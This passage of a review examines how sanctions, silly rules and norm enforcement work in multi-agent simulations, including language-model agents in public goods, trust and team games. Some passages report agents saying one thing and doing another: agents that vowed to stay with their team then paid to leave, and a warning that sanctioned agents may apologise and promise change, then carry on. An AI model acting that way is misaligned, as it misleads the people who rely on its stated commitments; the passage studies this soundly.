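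In a working version of their paper, Hadfield and Weingast (2010) found that law's capacity to coordinate enforcement depends on how unambiguously it classifies behaviour. If the caretaker's notice named only "inconsiderate behaviour", Ruth and Omar might each think there was an even chance that the other would take this to mean the music. Ruth would still expect to gain 1 point by going to the man's door, but Omar would expect 0, which is no more than he gets by staying at home. As the notice becomes vaguer, the people with least to gain are the first to stop taking part.

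A group can also come to punish the same things without a declared source, as the agents with the Classifier Norm Model did. But a chief can ban a new act in a day, whereas those agents could only learn that an act was disapproved of after enough of them had punished it.

Sarkar and colleagues define an effective institution as one that implements a correlated equilibrium among the punishers, meaning that nobody does better by punishing according to a private standard. (Their formula compares costs, so its inequality should point the other way.)

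### Working out which authority counts

A declaration is useful only if people know whose declarations the group follows. Sarkar and colleagues tested whether agents running on GPT-4 could find this out in an imaginary village called Skymeadow. At each step, one or more chieftains announce which of up to five kinds of fruit everyone should harvest. The villagers choose a fruit according to a fixed script and criticise anyone who chooses differently. A newcomer, told only to be a good citizen, has to work out which chieftain the villagers obey, if any.

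Some newcomers had an extra component, the normative module. For each action a newcomer is considering, the module uses the language model to predict whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise it. The module keeps a weight for every chieftain and lowers it when that chieftain's verdict differs from the villagers'. Suppose all weights start at 1 and each mismatch halves the weight of the chieftain concerned. After four rounds, a chieftain whom the villagers always follow still has a weight of 1, and one whom they never follow has a weight of 1/16.

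In the first experiment, the village had a single chieftain, whom the villagers ignored. Newcomers with the module often obeyed him when there was one other villager, but almost entirely stopped when there were five. Newcomers without it kept picking his fruit even though the others criticised them for it. The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers obeyed one of them. Newcomers with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while those without it often failed to settle on it.

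Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. They told the agents that the village did better if everyone picked the same fruit, but no payoff in the simulation depended on it. The experiment therefore tests whether a newcomer can find the authority, not whether having one makes a village better off. In a published transcript, the villagers urge one another to diversify the harvest and then all four pick bananas, which suggests that the agents' criticism was only loosely related to what they did.

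*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes explicit institutions outside the agents, and argues that autonomous agents need them to coordinate effectively. It builds on about two decades of research in which designers specify roles, groups and obligations independently of how each agent works inside. The argument is too strong as a general claim, because the berry planters of Vinitsky and colleagues came to agree on a colour without an explicit institution.

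### Paying for work that nobody wants

Shared sanctions can also lead agents to divide up work. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a settlement on a 10-by-10 grid where each agent repeatedly chooses to be a forager, a hunter, a cleaner or a soldier. The agents learn from their own payoffs, using the same rule as the learner in the public goods example. Hunters earn more than foragers, but only if enough of their neighbours hunt too. Cleaners stop waste from building up around them and soldiers protect their neighbours from raids, but neither role earns anything.

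When the agents couldn't sanction one another, they all became foragers. Nobody cleaned or stood guard, because neither earned a reward, and hunting rarely started, because at least five agents had to try it at once.

Yaman and colleagues then gave the group a table of sanctions. Each entry sets how many points an agent in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another role. The program changes the table at random, lets the agents learn their roles under the new table, and keeps the change if the group scores higher. The score is the average payoff minus 0.2 for every rule in the table, which favours simple schemes.

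In a version where waste could reduce each agent's score by 6 points, one search ended with two rules, under which hunters take 1.45 points from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters receives 4.8 points, and a hunter with one cleaner beside it keeps 5.4 of the 6 points it earns. The nine agents average 5.3 points, whereas nine hunters without a cleaner would eventually earn nothing because the waste would cancel out their whole catch.

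Selfish agents under such schemes also did better than agents that cared about their neighbours' payoffs but had no sanctions. But the scheme didn't always emerge. In a second game, where herders share a pasture, the charge for each rule made success rare in two of the five environments, where 4 and 7 out of 30 searches succeeded.

The table determines whether these agents sanction, and they have no choice about it. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a metanorm in the background. Punishing a forager also benefits the hunter, who keeps the 1.45 points. The model shows that selfish learners can divide up the work once everybody applies a good scheme, but it doesn't explain how they would come to apply one.

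The same simulations suggest why groups have pointless rules. In a settlement without waste or raids, one rule is enough to get everyone hunting. When Yaman and colleagues dropped the charge of 0.2 per rule, groups ended up with more than eight rules on average, about as many as in their random starting sets, and earned no more than groups with one rule. Most of the extra rules probably survived because they did no harm and nothing removed them.

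An outsider can also be wrong about what is pointless. In one version of the pasture game, the workers' labor did nothing for the grass, yet groups still learned to have workers. Each worker took a place that a herder would otherwise have filled, which prevented overgrazing.

### Harmless rules as evidence

Awá men, who are hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, although this doesn't seem to improve the arrows. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine trips. The men used nine of the arrows. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

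In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule silly if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though people may still care about it deeply. Their explanation is that each time people enforce a silly rule, they show that they still punish violations, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the group can use this information.

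In the model, members of a group meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. An outsider complies with the rule if the bystander is the kind of person who punishes violations, and breaks it if not. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the outsider's choice doesn't affect the victim's points. Under both kinds of rule, both members see whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small number of points, c, at every meeting to signal that they punish. Any member can leave for good and earn 0 from then on.

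If 60 per cent of members are punishers, a victim gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average under an important rule, so staying in the group is worthwhile. But members don't know the true share, so they estimate it as α / (α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers they have counted. A member with counts of 30 and 20 estimates 0.60, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers this only to 0.59. If something makes members less confident, so that these counts shrink to 1.2 and 0.8, the estimate is still 0.60, but one more non-punisher lowers it to 0.40, and the member may leave a group that was worth staying in.

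Silly rules give the member more evidence about how many bystanders punish. If nine meetings in ten fall under silly rules, the member sees ten bystanders for each time it risks losing a point. If six of those ten are punishers, its estimate of the share of punishers returns to 0.60, and each new observation changes that estimate much less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When silly rules covered nine-tenths of meetings, about 75 per cent of the groups hit by a shock to confidence still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members. In another test the shock was justified, because only 40 per cent of members were punishers and members lost by staying. Groups with many silly rules then broke up soonest, which was better for their members.

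These benefits depend on c being small. A punisher is the victim in half of its meetings, so with 60 per cent punishers it gains 0.1 points per important meeting. If there are nine silly meetings for every important one, it also loses c points ten times. When c is 0.0005, the loss is 0.005 points, which is small compared with the gain. When c is 0.02, the loss is 0.2 points, twice the gain, and the punisher should leave. In the simulations, when c was 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while groups with few kept their size. Silly rules also had only drawbacks when members already had a good estimate of how many punishers there were.

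The argument fails if people enforce some rules and not others. In the model, a punisher punishes every violation, so someone who objects to a forbidden feather would also object to theft. In a town where everyone polices dress and nobody reports burglary, a newcomer who judged by the dress code would feel safer than she was. The model also leaves out the burden of obeying, because it treats the people who obey or break the rules as outsiders whose payoffs don't count. The Awá men, by contrast, spend hours of their own time obeying.

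### Harmless rules as practice

In a 2022 experiment by Köster and colleagues, agents benefit from a harmless rule because it gives them more practice at punishing, not because they draw any conclusions from it.

Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, look for berries in a small world for 1,000 steps. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. They taste as good as the rest, but 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts getting 1 point per berry instead of 4. Agents can also fire a punishing beam at one another.

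| Event | Agent that acts | Agent punished |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4, or +1 once poisoned | – |
| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 |

Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry is forbidden and no agent is marked. In the second, pink berries are forbidden, and an agent that eats one changes to a colour that the other agents can see but it can't. In the third, a harmless berry is also forbidden, and eating it leaves the same mark.

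With no rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. An agent that eats a berry every ten steps and spends 500 steps poisoned loses 150 points, but it has eaten ten other berries by the time the poison takes effect and cannot easily tell which one caused it. The learning program also processed experience in stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and the start of its effect never fell within the same stretch. A longer stretch or a shorter delay might have made the rule less necessary.

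With a rule, the agents at first fired almost at random. They soon stopped firing at unmarked agents, which lost them 20 points each time. An agent gains by firing only if it hits a marked target more than 57 per cent of the time, so it has to learn to recognise the mark, approach and aim. As agents became better at this, punishment followed violations more quickly and more often. An agent that ate a pink berry now lost 35 points soon afterwards, and could connect the loss with the berry. Since the berry is worth only 4 points, an agent does better to avoid it once punishment follows more than about one time in nine. Violations then became rare, and so did punishments.

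The second forbidden berry speeds up the early stages because more agents carry the mark, which gives everyone more chances to practise punishing. The mark looks the same whichever berry caused it, and agents chase and aim the same way, so what an agent learns from punishing harmless violations also helps it punish harmful ones. Compliance doesn't carry over, because an agent has to learn to avoid each berry separately, but it learns to do so faster when the others punish reliably.

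The data fit this account. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules for about a billion steps. Populations with the harmless rule at first ate more forbidden berries and punished more. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned. Between about 300 and 600 million steps, they earned significantly more than populations without the harmless rule, though after a correction for multiple tests the difference remained significant only up to 500 million.

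The researchers also put single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the harmless rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat a pink berry. If practice is the reason, populations that punished more early on should have spent less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong with one rule (−0.79), but with two rules it was weaker (−0.39) and could be chance. The two-rule populations all punished a lot, so they differed less from one another, which can make a correlation harder to detect. Still, the mechanism is meant to explain the two-rule condition, and the evidence for it is weaker there.

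The harmless rule helps because it gives agents more violations to practice punishing. It stops helping once they can punish well, which is why the advantage appeared only in the middle of training. A rule against eating a second poisonous berry would give the same practice and prevent more harm.

Each correct punishment also lowers the group's total score by 20 points, and each mistaken one lowers it by 55. The agents give up a good food as well. They lose little by this here, because berries are plentiful, but the loss could outweigh the benefit where food is scarce.

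Two features of the design limit the result's scope. First, the designers decided which berries to forbid and paid agents 15 points for punishing, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't explain where a harmless rule comes from or why anyone would enforce it. Second, the poison hurts only the agent that eats it. The rule against pink berries is also silly by the definition of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, since nobody else benefits directly when an agent obeys it. The result applies to rules that protect people from delayed harm to themselves, such as food taboos. In a social dilemma, punishment has to outweigh the violator's gain as well as give earlier feedback.

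Köster and colleagues suggest that the beam could also stand for a message, such as a raised eyebrow that shames someone. In the simulation, the agents learn only from the 35 points, but punishment helps them mainly because it immediately shows them which berry to avoid. If they could understand a simple warning about pink berries, they would need much less practice at punishing, and the harmless rule would lose most of its value.

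### Telling a rule from a habit

A newcomer can learn from a harmless rule only if it can tell the rule apart from things others just happen to do. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that discussed exam questions. Two established agents followed an arbitrary norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the norm, they replied only "No response", and it had to answer the question without their help. In one experiment, the established agents also had quirks that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks.

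Copying everything is a sensible strategy when it has no downside, since the norm is bound to be among the things copied. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and adding quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The models mostly kept copying, and both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the model that was best at learning the norms. The word limit alone may explain part of this drop.

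GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still completed every task without a violation under six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. This test was easier because the model had already mastered the norms and the sanctions were clearer. In NormGym, a red cross appears as soon as someone breaks the norm, while a newcomer who gets "No response" in the other test has to guess what was missing.

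Even a learner that recognises every enforced rule can go wrong if it treats them all alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a learner would expect speed limits to vary from place to place as freely as dress codes, although speeding is dangerous everywhere. If it couldn't follow every rule at once, it would relax them all equally, even though people would much rather it broke a dress code than a speed limit.

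## How do sanctions work on agents built from language models?

A reinforcement learner responds to a penalty because the penalty lowers a number it has stored. In agents built from language models, the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, usually stay fixed during an experiment. The agent instead reads a prompt describing its situation before each decision. If another player takes 3 tokens from the agent, the prompt may include that fact, and gossip and reprimands arrive the same way. The loss and the disapproval, which experiments with people tried to separate, therefore both reach the agent as text, and each can affect the agent only if it is in the prompt.

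### A sanction as information

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Joel Leibo and colleagues propose that people act in much the same way. An agent combines what it observes with relevant memories and predicts what someone like itself would do in that situation. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably take the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden should affect her more than Bob's request, and she will recall it whenever she sees apples.

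Write p(a | c) for the probability that the agent takes action a in context c. Suppose that it would normally prefer a′ to a:

p(a′ | c) > p(a | c).

A sanction against a′ is information s, coming from other people, that reverses this order when it joins the context:

p(a′ | c + s) < p(a | c + s).

This definition of a sanction does not involve reward. Suppose an agent would drop a wrapper with probability 0.7 and carry it home with probability 0.3. If reading that a passer-by scowled at a litterer lowers the probability of littering to 0.4, the scowl is a sanction. If the probability fell only to 0.6, littering would still be the more likely choice, and the scowl would not count. A second definition in the same paper requires only that the disapproved act become less likely, which seems better, since many real sanctions change behaviour only a little.

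Both definitions are too broad on their own. A neighbour who mentions that the river path has flooded also makes people less likely to take it, without disapproving of anyone. Elsewhere, Leibo and colleagues describe sanctions as conveying approval or disapproval, and without that condition the neighbour's remark would count as a sanction.

The theory easily accounts for sanctions that never reach the person they are about. For example, someone may tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister doesn't hear the remark and loses nothing by it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave, and may criticise or vote differently later. In a payoff model, the modeller would have to put a number on each of these later effects, whereas this theory treats the remark as another memory that can influence what the friend does. Agents also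 have to learn which signs express disapproval, so a hand gesture can be an insult in one place and meaningless in another.

According to the theory, lasting change can occur when repeated experience moves a norm from memory into the weights. The experiments described below did not change the weights, so they can only test how sanctions work while the sanctions or their consequences are still in the prompt.

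### The case for incentives

An economist would explain the same behaviour by saying that sanctions change payoffs, and people cooperate when doing so gives them a higher payoff. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives have effects but think their theory can reproduce those effects. For example, if a model trained on business writing is given a context in which the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, it will continue with the kind of thing firms do to raise profits. They prefer their theory because it needs only one mechanism and doesn't require anyone to choose payoff numbers, where a small change can alter the result.

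Building agents from a language model is not clearly simpler, because the modeller still has to choose a model and write a prompt, and small changes to either can alter the result. The theory that these agents produce the likely continuation of a text rules out little until someone specifies the text, since almost any behaviour could be the likely continuation of some text. An incentive theory makes a prediction that is easier to refute, which is that a penalty of a given size should deter equally well whatever people call it. An experimenter can test this by keeping the penalty the same and changing the words used to describe it.

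### Early experiments with costly punishment

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of one model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. The better-scoring half survived each game, and newcomers read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could give up resources to punish others, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher. The Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

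Something like Axelrod's metanorm arose in a simulation by Horiguchi and colleagues, but the agents could also turn against the norm. In two of the ten runs where the prompt made them very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated. They also punished those who punished cheating, apparently because they saw such punishment as disrupting order, even though the penalty was the same as in other runs.

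In both experiments, a strategy's score also determined its share of the next generation. Penalties could therefore change the population by selection, as in Axelrod's games, even if no agent learned from them.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, removed selection and let agents choose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent chose a group and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members shared it equally. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens, each of which either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

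If all seven agents are in one group, a token in the pot returns 1.6 / 7 = 0.23 tokens to its owner, so an agent that contributes all 20 loses 15.4. To offset this loss with rewards, each of the other six would have to give a contributor about 2.6 tokens more than they give a free-rider. With penalties, less than 1 token from each would be enough.

| Agents | Average contribution | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Penalties per reward | Share of free-riders |
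|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
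| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, so agents that reward everyone equally end up where they started, and the rewards only signal approval. This seems to have happened with Llama. Its agents' contributions should have earned each of them about 51 tokens a round, but they earned only 47, which implies roughly one penalty per agent. They gave 0.06 penalties per reward, so each agent must have given away about 18 of its 20 sanctioning tokens as rewards.

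According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders. This fits o1-mini well, but agents running on o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode, though they contributed around half their tokens whatever happened. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each because of the cost.

The experiment also can't show how much effect the sanctions had. Agents chose their own group, so models that were already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to join the group with sanctions. GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished anyone, yet none of them free-rode. A control in which the same models had no access to sanctions would help isolate the effect. Both groups probably received the extra 20 tokens, because the reported earnings of o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort are too high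 otherwise. But the paper describes the tokens as going only to the group with sanctions, which would have given agents a good reason to join it.

### Adding a punishment stage

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) included a control by having agents play the same game with and without its punishment stage. Herrmann and colleagues had used this game in 16 cities. The agents ran on six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the model's weights).

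In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the punishment stage raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them at every size, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. Teo then changed the prompt's word for the penalty, which had been "deduction" in the main comparison, and kept the penalty's cost the same.

| Final-round contribution | No punishment stage | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
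|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

No label was consistently best or worst, and harsher words did not consistently lower contributions. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not the connotation of its name, reduced cooperation. But the labels made as much difference as the punishment stage. At 14 billion parameters, agents contributed 4.8 tokens more when the prompt said "punishment" than when it said "points", while adding the punishment stage had lowered contributions by only 2.2. At 7 billion parameters, agents facing a "fee" contributed slightly more than agents facing no penalty at all. These gaps may be noise, in which case the drop of about 2 tokens could be noise too. Otherwise, the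 wording matters, though no one has explained the pattern of its effects.

Punishment may have failed to help for a simpler reason, which is that the agents may not have been told about it. The published prompts for the contribution decision list past contributions and earnings, but they don't mention the punishment stage or any points received. If agents in the punishment condition read these same prompts, an agent that lost tokens could see at most that it had earned less than expected. Such a penalty would hardly be a sanction as Leibo and colleagues define it, because nothing in the agent's context would show that someone disapproved.

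The agents also often punished the wrong players. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more were punished more, as in the cities with antisocial punishment. At 32 billion, low contributors were punished more. Agents that had just lost tokens to punishment were no more likely to punish in the next round, so revenge doesn't explain the bad targeting.

All the figures on punishment may understate how much agents tried to punish. Agents answered in free text, and the program recorded a zero when it could not find a number in an answer. Teo thinks this hardly affects the results on targeting. That is reasonable if these failures were random, though even then the missing penalties would make every pattern look weaker than it was. If the game also used the recorded zeros, some free-riders escaped penalties that other agents had meant to impose.

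### What punishing says about the punisher

Someone who sees a punishment also learns about the person who imposed it. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used agents built on GPT-4o to repeat two experiments originally run on people, and reported the human results beside their own. The first was a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues on third-party punishment, in which someone who has lost nothing pays to punish another person's selfishness.

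In the agents' version, one player has $10 and gives none of it to a second player. An onlooker can pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. Another player, the chooser, then learns what the onlooker did and decides how much money to entrust to her. The experimenter triples this sum, and the onlooker decides what share to return.

| | People | GPT-4o agents | Agents not asked to consider their partner |
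|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent to punishers | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| Share sent to non-punishers | 45% | 41% | 48% |
| Share returned by punishers | 45% | 55% | 59% |
| Share returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% | 49% |

People trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. Language-model agents reproduced both results, but only after Cross and colleagues added to their prompts. At first every agent punished, which left no non-punishers for comparison, so the researchers gave each agent a persona, such as an altruistic charity director or a ruthless executive. The agents deciding how much to trust others still trusted everyone about equally until the researchers also prompted them to consider what a person's past actions showed about that person's character.

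It is unsurprising that punishers returned more, because the same persona guided both decisions and each persona included a tendency to cooperate. The choosers' trust is more informative because it shows that GPT-4o can treat a punishment as evidence of good character when a prompt directs it to think about character, but doesn't do so by default.

The agents' good reputation did not cover the cost of punishing. If the second game also starts with $10, a punisher has about $15 after the tripling and keeps $6.70, but has already spent $2 on punishing. A non-punisher has $12.30 and keeps $6.80.

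Sixty-five per cent of agents punished when the chooser would find out, compared with 49 per cent when nobody would. Cross and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for reputation, and the punishment that occurred even when nobody would find out to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness. They present this as a prediction about people but did not test it.

### Gossip and exclusion

The second human experiment, by Feinberg and colleagues in 2014, tested sanctions that don't directly take money from the offender. Groups of four played a public goods game for six rounds and changed partners after every round. Each player had 10 points per round, and the pot doubled. In one version, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote on whom to exclude. A player who received two votes sat out the next round and earned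 nothing from it.

| Total contributed over six rounds, out of 60 | People | GPT-4o agents | The same agents, with a prompt about strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 17.5 | 27.4 | 12.5 |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

Gossip raised contributions among both people and agents, but the option to exclude added almost nothing to the agents' contributions until Cross and colleagues introduced the strategy prompt. With that prompt, the three versions ranked in the same order by contributions as they had among people. The agents' contributions also fell over time without gossip and rose with exclusion, as in the human experiment. With gossip alone, people's contributions fell over the rounds, while the agents' stayed level.

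The conditions rank in the same order for people and agents, but the effects differ in size. Gossip added 12 points among people and 18 among the agents with the strategy prompt. Exclusion added another 13 points among people but only 5 among those agents. The threat of a real loss thus had a smaller effect on the agents than on people, while the gossip message had a larger one.

It would be risky to rely heavily on this, because the strategy prompt was not neutral. In it, Cross and colleagues told agents to focus selfishly on their own earnings, and asked whether they should cooperate more or less as the rounds progressed in the version of the game they were playing. Cross and colleagues also tried several prompts and kept the one that fitted best. An agent that reproduces human behaviour after such a search may do so for reasons that have little to do with how people think.

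Letting agents talk before each round raised the total from 35.8 to 38.2 points. The gain was largest in the first round, before any agent had a reputation. Similarly, messages about how much to contribute got cooperation started in Valencia. Neither game had a way to check whether the gossip was true, a problem that any real reporting system has to solve.

### Reprimands, apologies and repayment

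A sanction can also affect the offender's victim. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested this with 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named teams shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then read a scripted continuation in which two members of its own team persecuted it for five rounds while the rest of the team went along.

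The script then had either nothing happen, the offenders apologise, the offenders give back the points they had taken, or the rest of the team publicly reprimand them. Fifteen rounds after the persecution ended, the victim rated how strongly it identified with each team. The scores below are the rating for its own team minus the rating for the other, and can range from −6 to 6.

| Model | Nothing | Apology | Repayment | Reprimand |
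|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, although it gave the victim nothing and took nothing from the offenders. Repayment did no better than an apology on most of them. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the same order when it divided ten points, favouring its own team by 2.3 points after no response, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. Under all four conditions, victims running on the stronger models gave the offenders themselves about 0 points.

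Chen argues that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, and that a reprimand shows them what the group stands for. That fits the results, but the reprimand also came from different agents, the bystanders, who had gone along with the persecution and changed sides only in this condition. A further condition in which the bystanders repaid the victim would show whether the message or its source made the difference. The offenders' behavior was scripted, so the experiment could not test whether a reprimand would have improved it.

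In another of Chen's scripts, an agent could give up 1 of its 10 points to publicly disown a teammate who had been caught cheating. On 14 of the 15 models, at least 96 per cent of agents did so. If the team had already condemned the cheat, the share fell from 100 to 67 per cent on GPT-4.1, perhaps because another condemnation seemed less necessary. If the team had excused the cheat, only 44 per cent of GPT-4.1 agents and 8 per cent of o3 agents gave up the point. These agents followed the group's judgement of what deserved a sanction, much as newcomers to Skymeadow followed its chieftain's.

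Agents also used reputation. In one scripted history, both teams favoured their own members, but one teammate had always been stingy to the agent and one outsider had always been generous to it. The 11 more capable OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest followed the team label over the individual's record and gave more to the teammate.

Chen's results also show why it matters to measure what agents do as well as what they say. When the other team persecuted them and a neutral third team was available, agents built on several models said they would never leave their own team. Many then gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. Anagnou and Salge warn that a sanctioned agent may similarly apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before.

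### After the officers leave

If a sanction works only while it is in the model's context, compliance should fade once enforcement ends and the context no longer mentions it. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It simulated a small town where agents had to decide whether to cross on red to escape a fire. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama-3-70B, and their prompts asked them to judge whether breaking a rule was justified.

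GPT-4o agents broke the rule 81 per cent of the time when no officer was present. When an officer at a crossing told them to hold back, they obeyed 94 per cent of the time. The next day, with the officers gone, agents broke the rule at 4 to 9 per cent of opportunities, about the same as in a town that had never had officers.

Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers' influence did not last, but elsewhere in the paper they say it persists after enforcement ends. The result supports neither claim, because the fire was out by the second day and nobody had much reason to cross on red. The officers also gave instructions and imposed no penalties. A better test would have kept the fire burning after the officers left. The jaywalking experiment in the same paper could also have tested whether the influence lasted, since its agents were late for a meeting on both days. But the officer appeared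 only on the second day, and the experiment did not continue after he left.

### Do the models recognise the game?

Language models learn from text that includes many textbooks and papers on public goods games and their results. Anagnou and Salge point out that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues even began their prompt by telling the agent it was in a public goods game. An agent that free-rides may be repeating the textbook answer for a selfish player, and one that joins the group with sanctions may be repeating what Gürerk's participants did. Agents whose contributions collapsed did mention the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution, far more often than agents that kept cooperating.

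When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put the game into a narrative, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. This makes it unlikely that the game's name alone caused the difference, but a model could recognise the game's structure under another name.

Teo has more direct evidence that a model can respond to the type of game without working out the details. The largest Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games predicts. But the model nearly always contributed as much as before when the prompt announced the final round, after which nobody could retaliate. People typically contribute somewhat less in the last round.

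Leibo and colleagues might reply that people also decide by recognising the kind of situation they are in. If so, recognition doesn't invalidate these experiments, but it limits how far their results apply to other settings. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has instructions to get a good deal and some trained inclination to be helpful, but no table of payoffs. Its reaction to a sanction would depend on what it treats as being at stake, whereas in the experiments the description of points and earnings had already settled that.

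Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Bito and colleagues in which six language models each voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer, after hearing others argue for the opposite choice. Five of the six gave in more often when others could react to their vote, for instance because the ballot was named or the vote would count in a performance review. The models received no payoff for agreeing, so the prospect of disapproval seems to have been enough. This fits the view that sanctions work by conveying information better than the view that they work by changing an agent's score.

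Most of the models in this section were old by December 2026. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games in early 2025, and much of the other evidence comes from GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Only Chen's experiments include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they don't include a public goods game, so it is still unclear whether current reasoning models free-ride as o1-mini did.

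Recent models can differ sharply from one another, even when they come from the same company. A reprimand restored the victim's attachment to its team on all three Claude models. But when a teammate cheated, every agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 paid to disown that teammate, compared with 12 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and none on Claude Opus 5.5.

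## How can sanctions be set, adjusted and protected from misuse?

Agents can react very differently to the same sanction, so a designer who fixes a penalty in advance may get it badly wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate this with a file-sharing network that blocks members who download files without sharing any. If every block lasts 30 minutes, a member who would have reformed after 10 stays out 20 minutes longer than necessary, and the network goes without the files that member would have shared. Another member may gain so much by not sharing that a 30-minute block doesn't deter it. One solution is to adjust the penalty based on how agents respond.

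### Adjusting to the number of defectors

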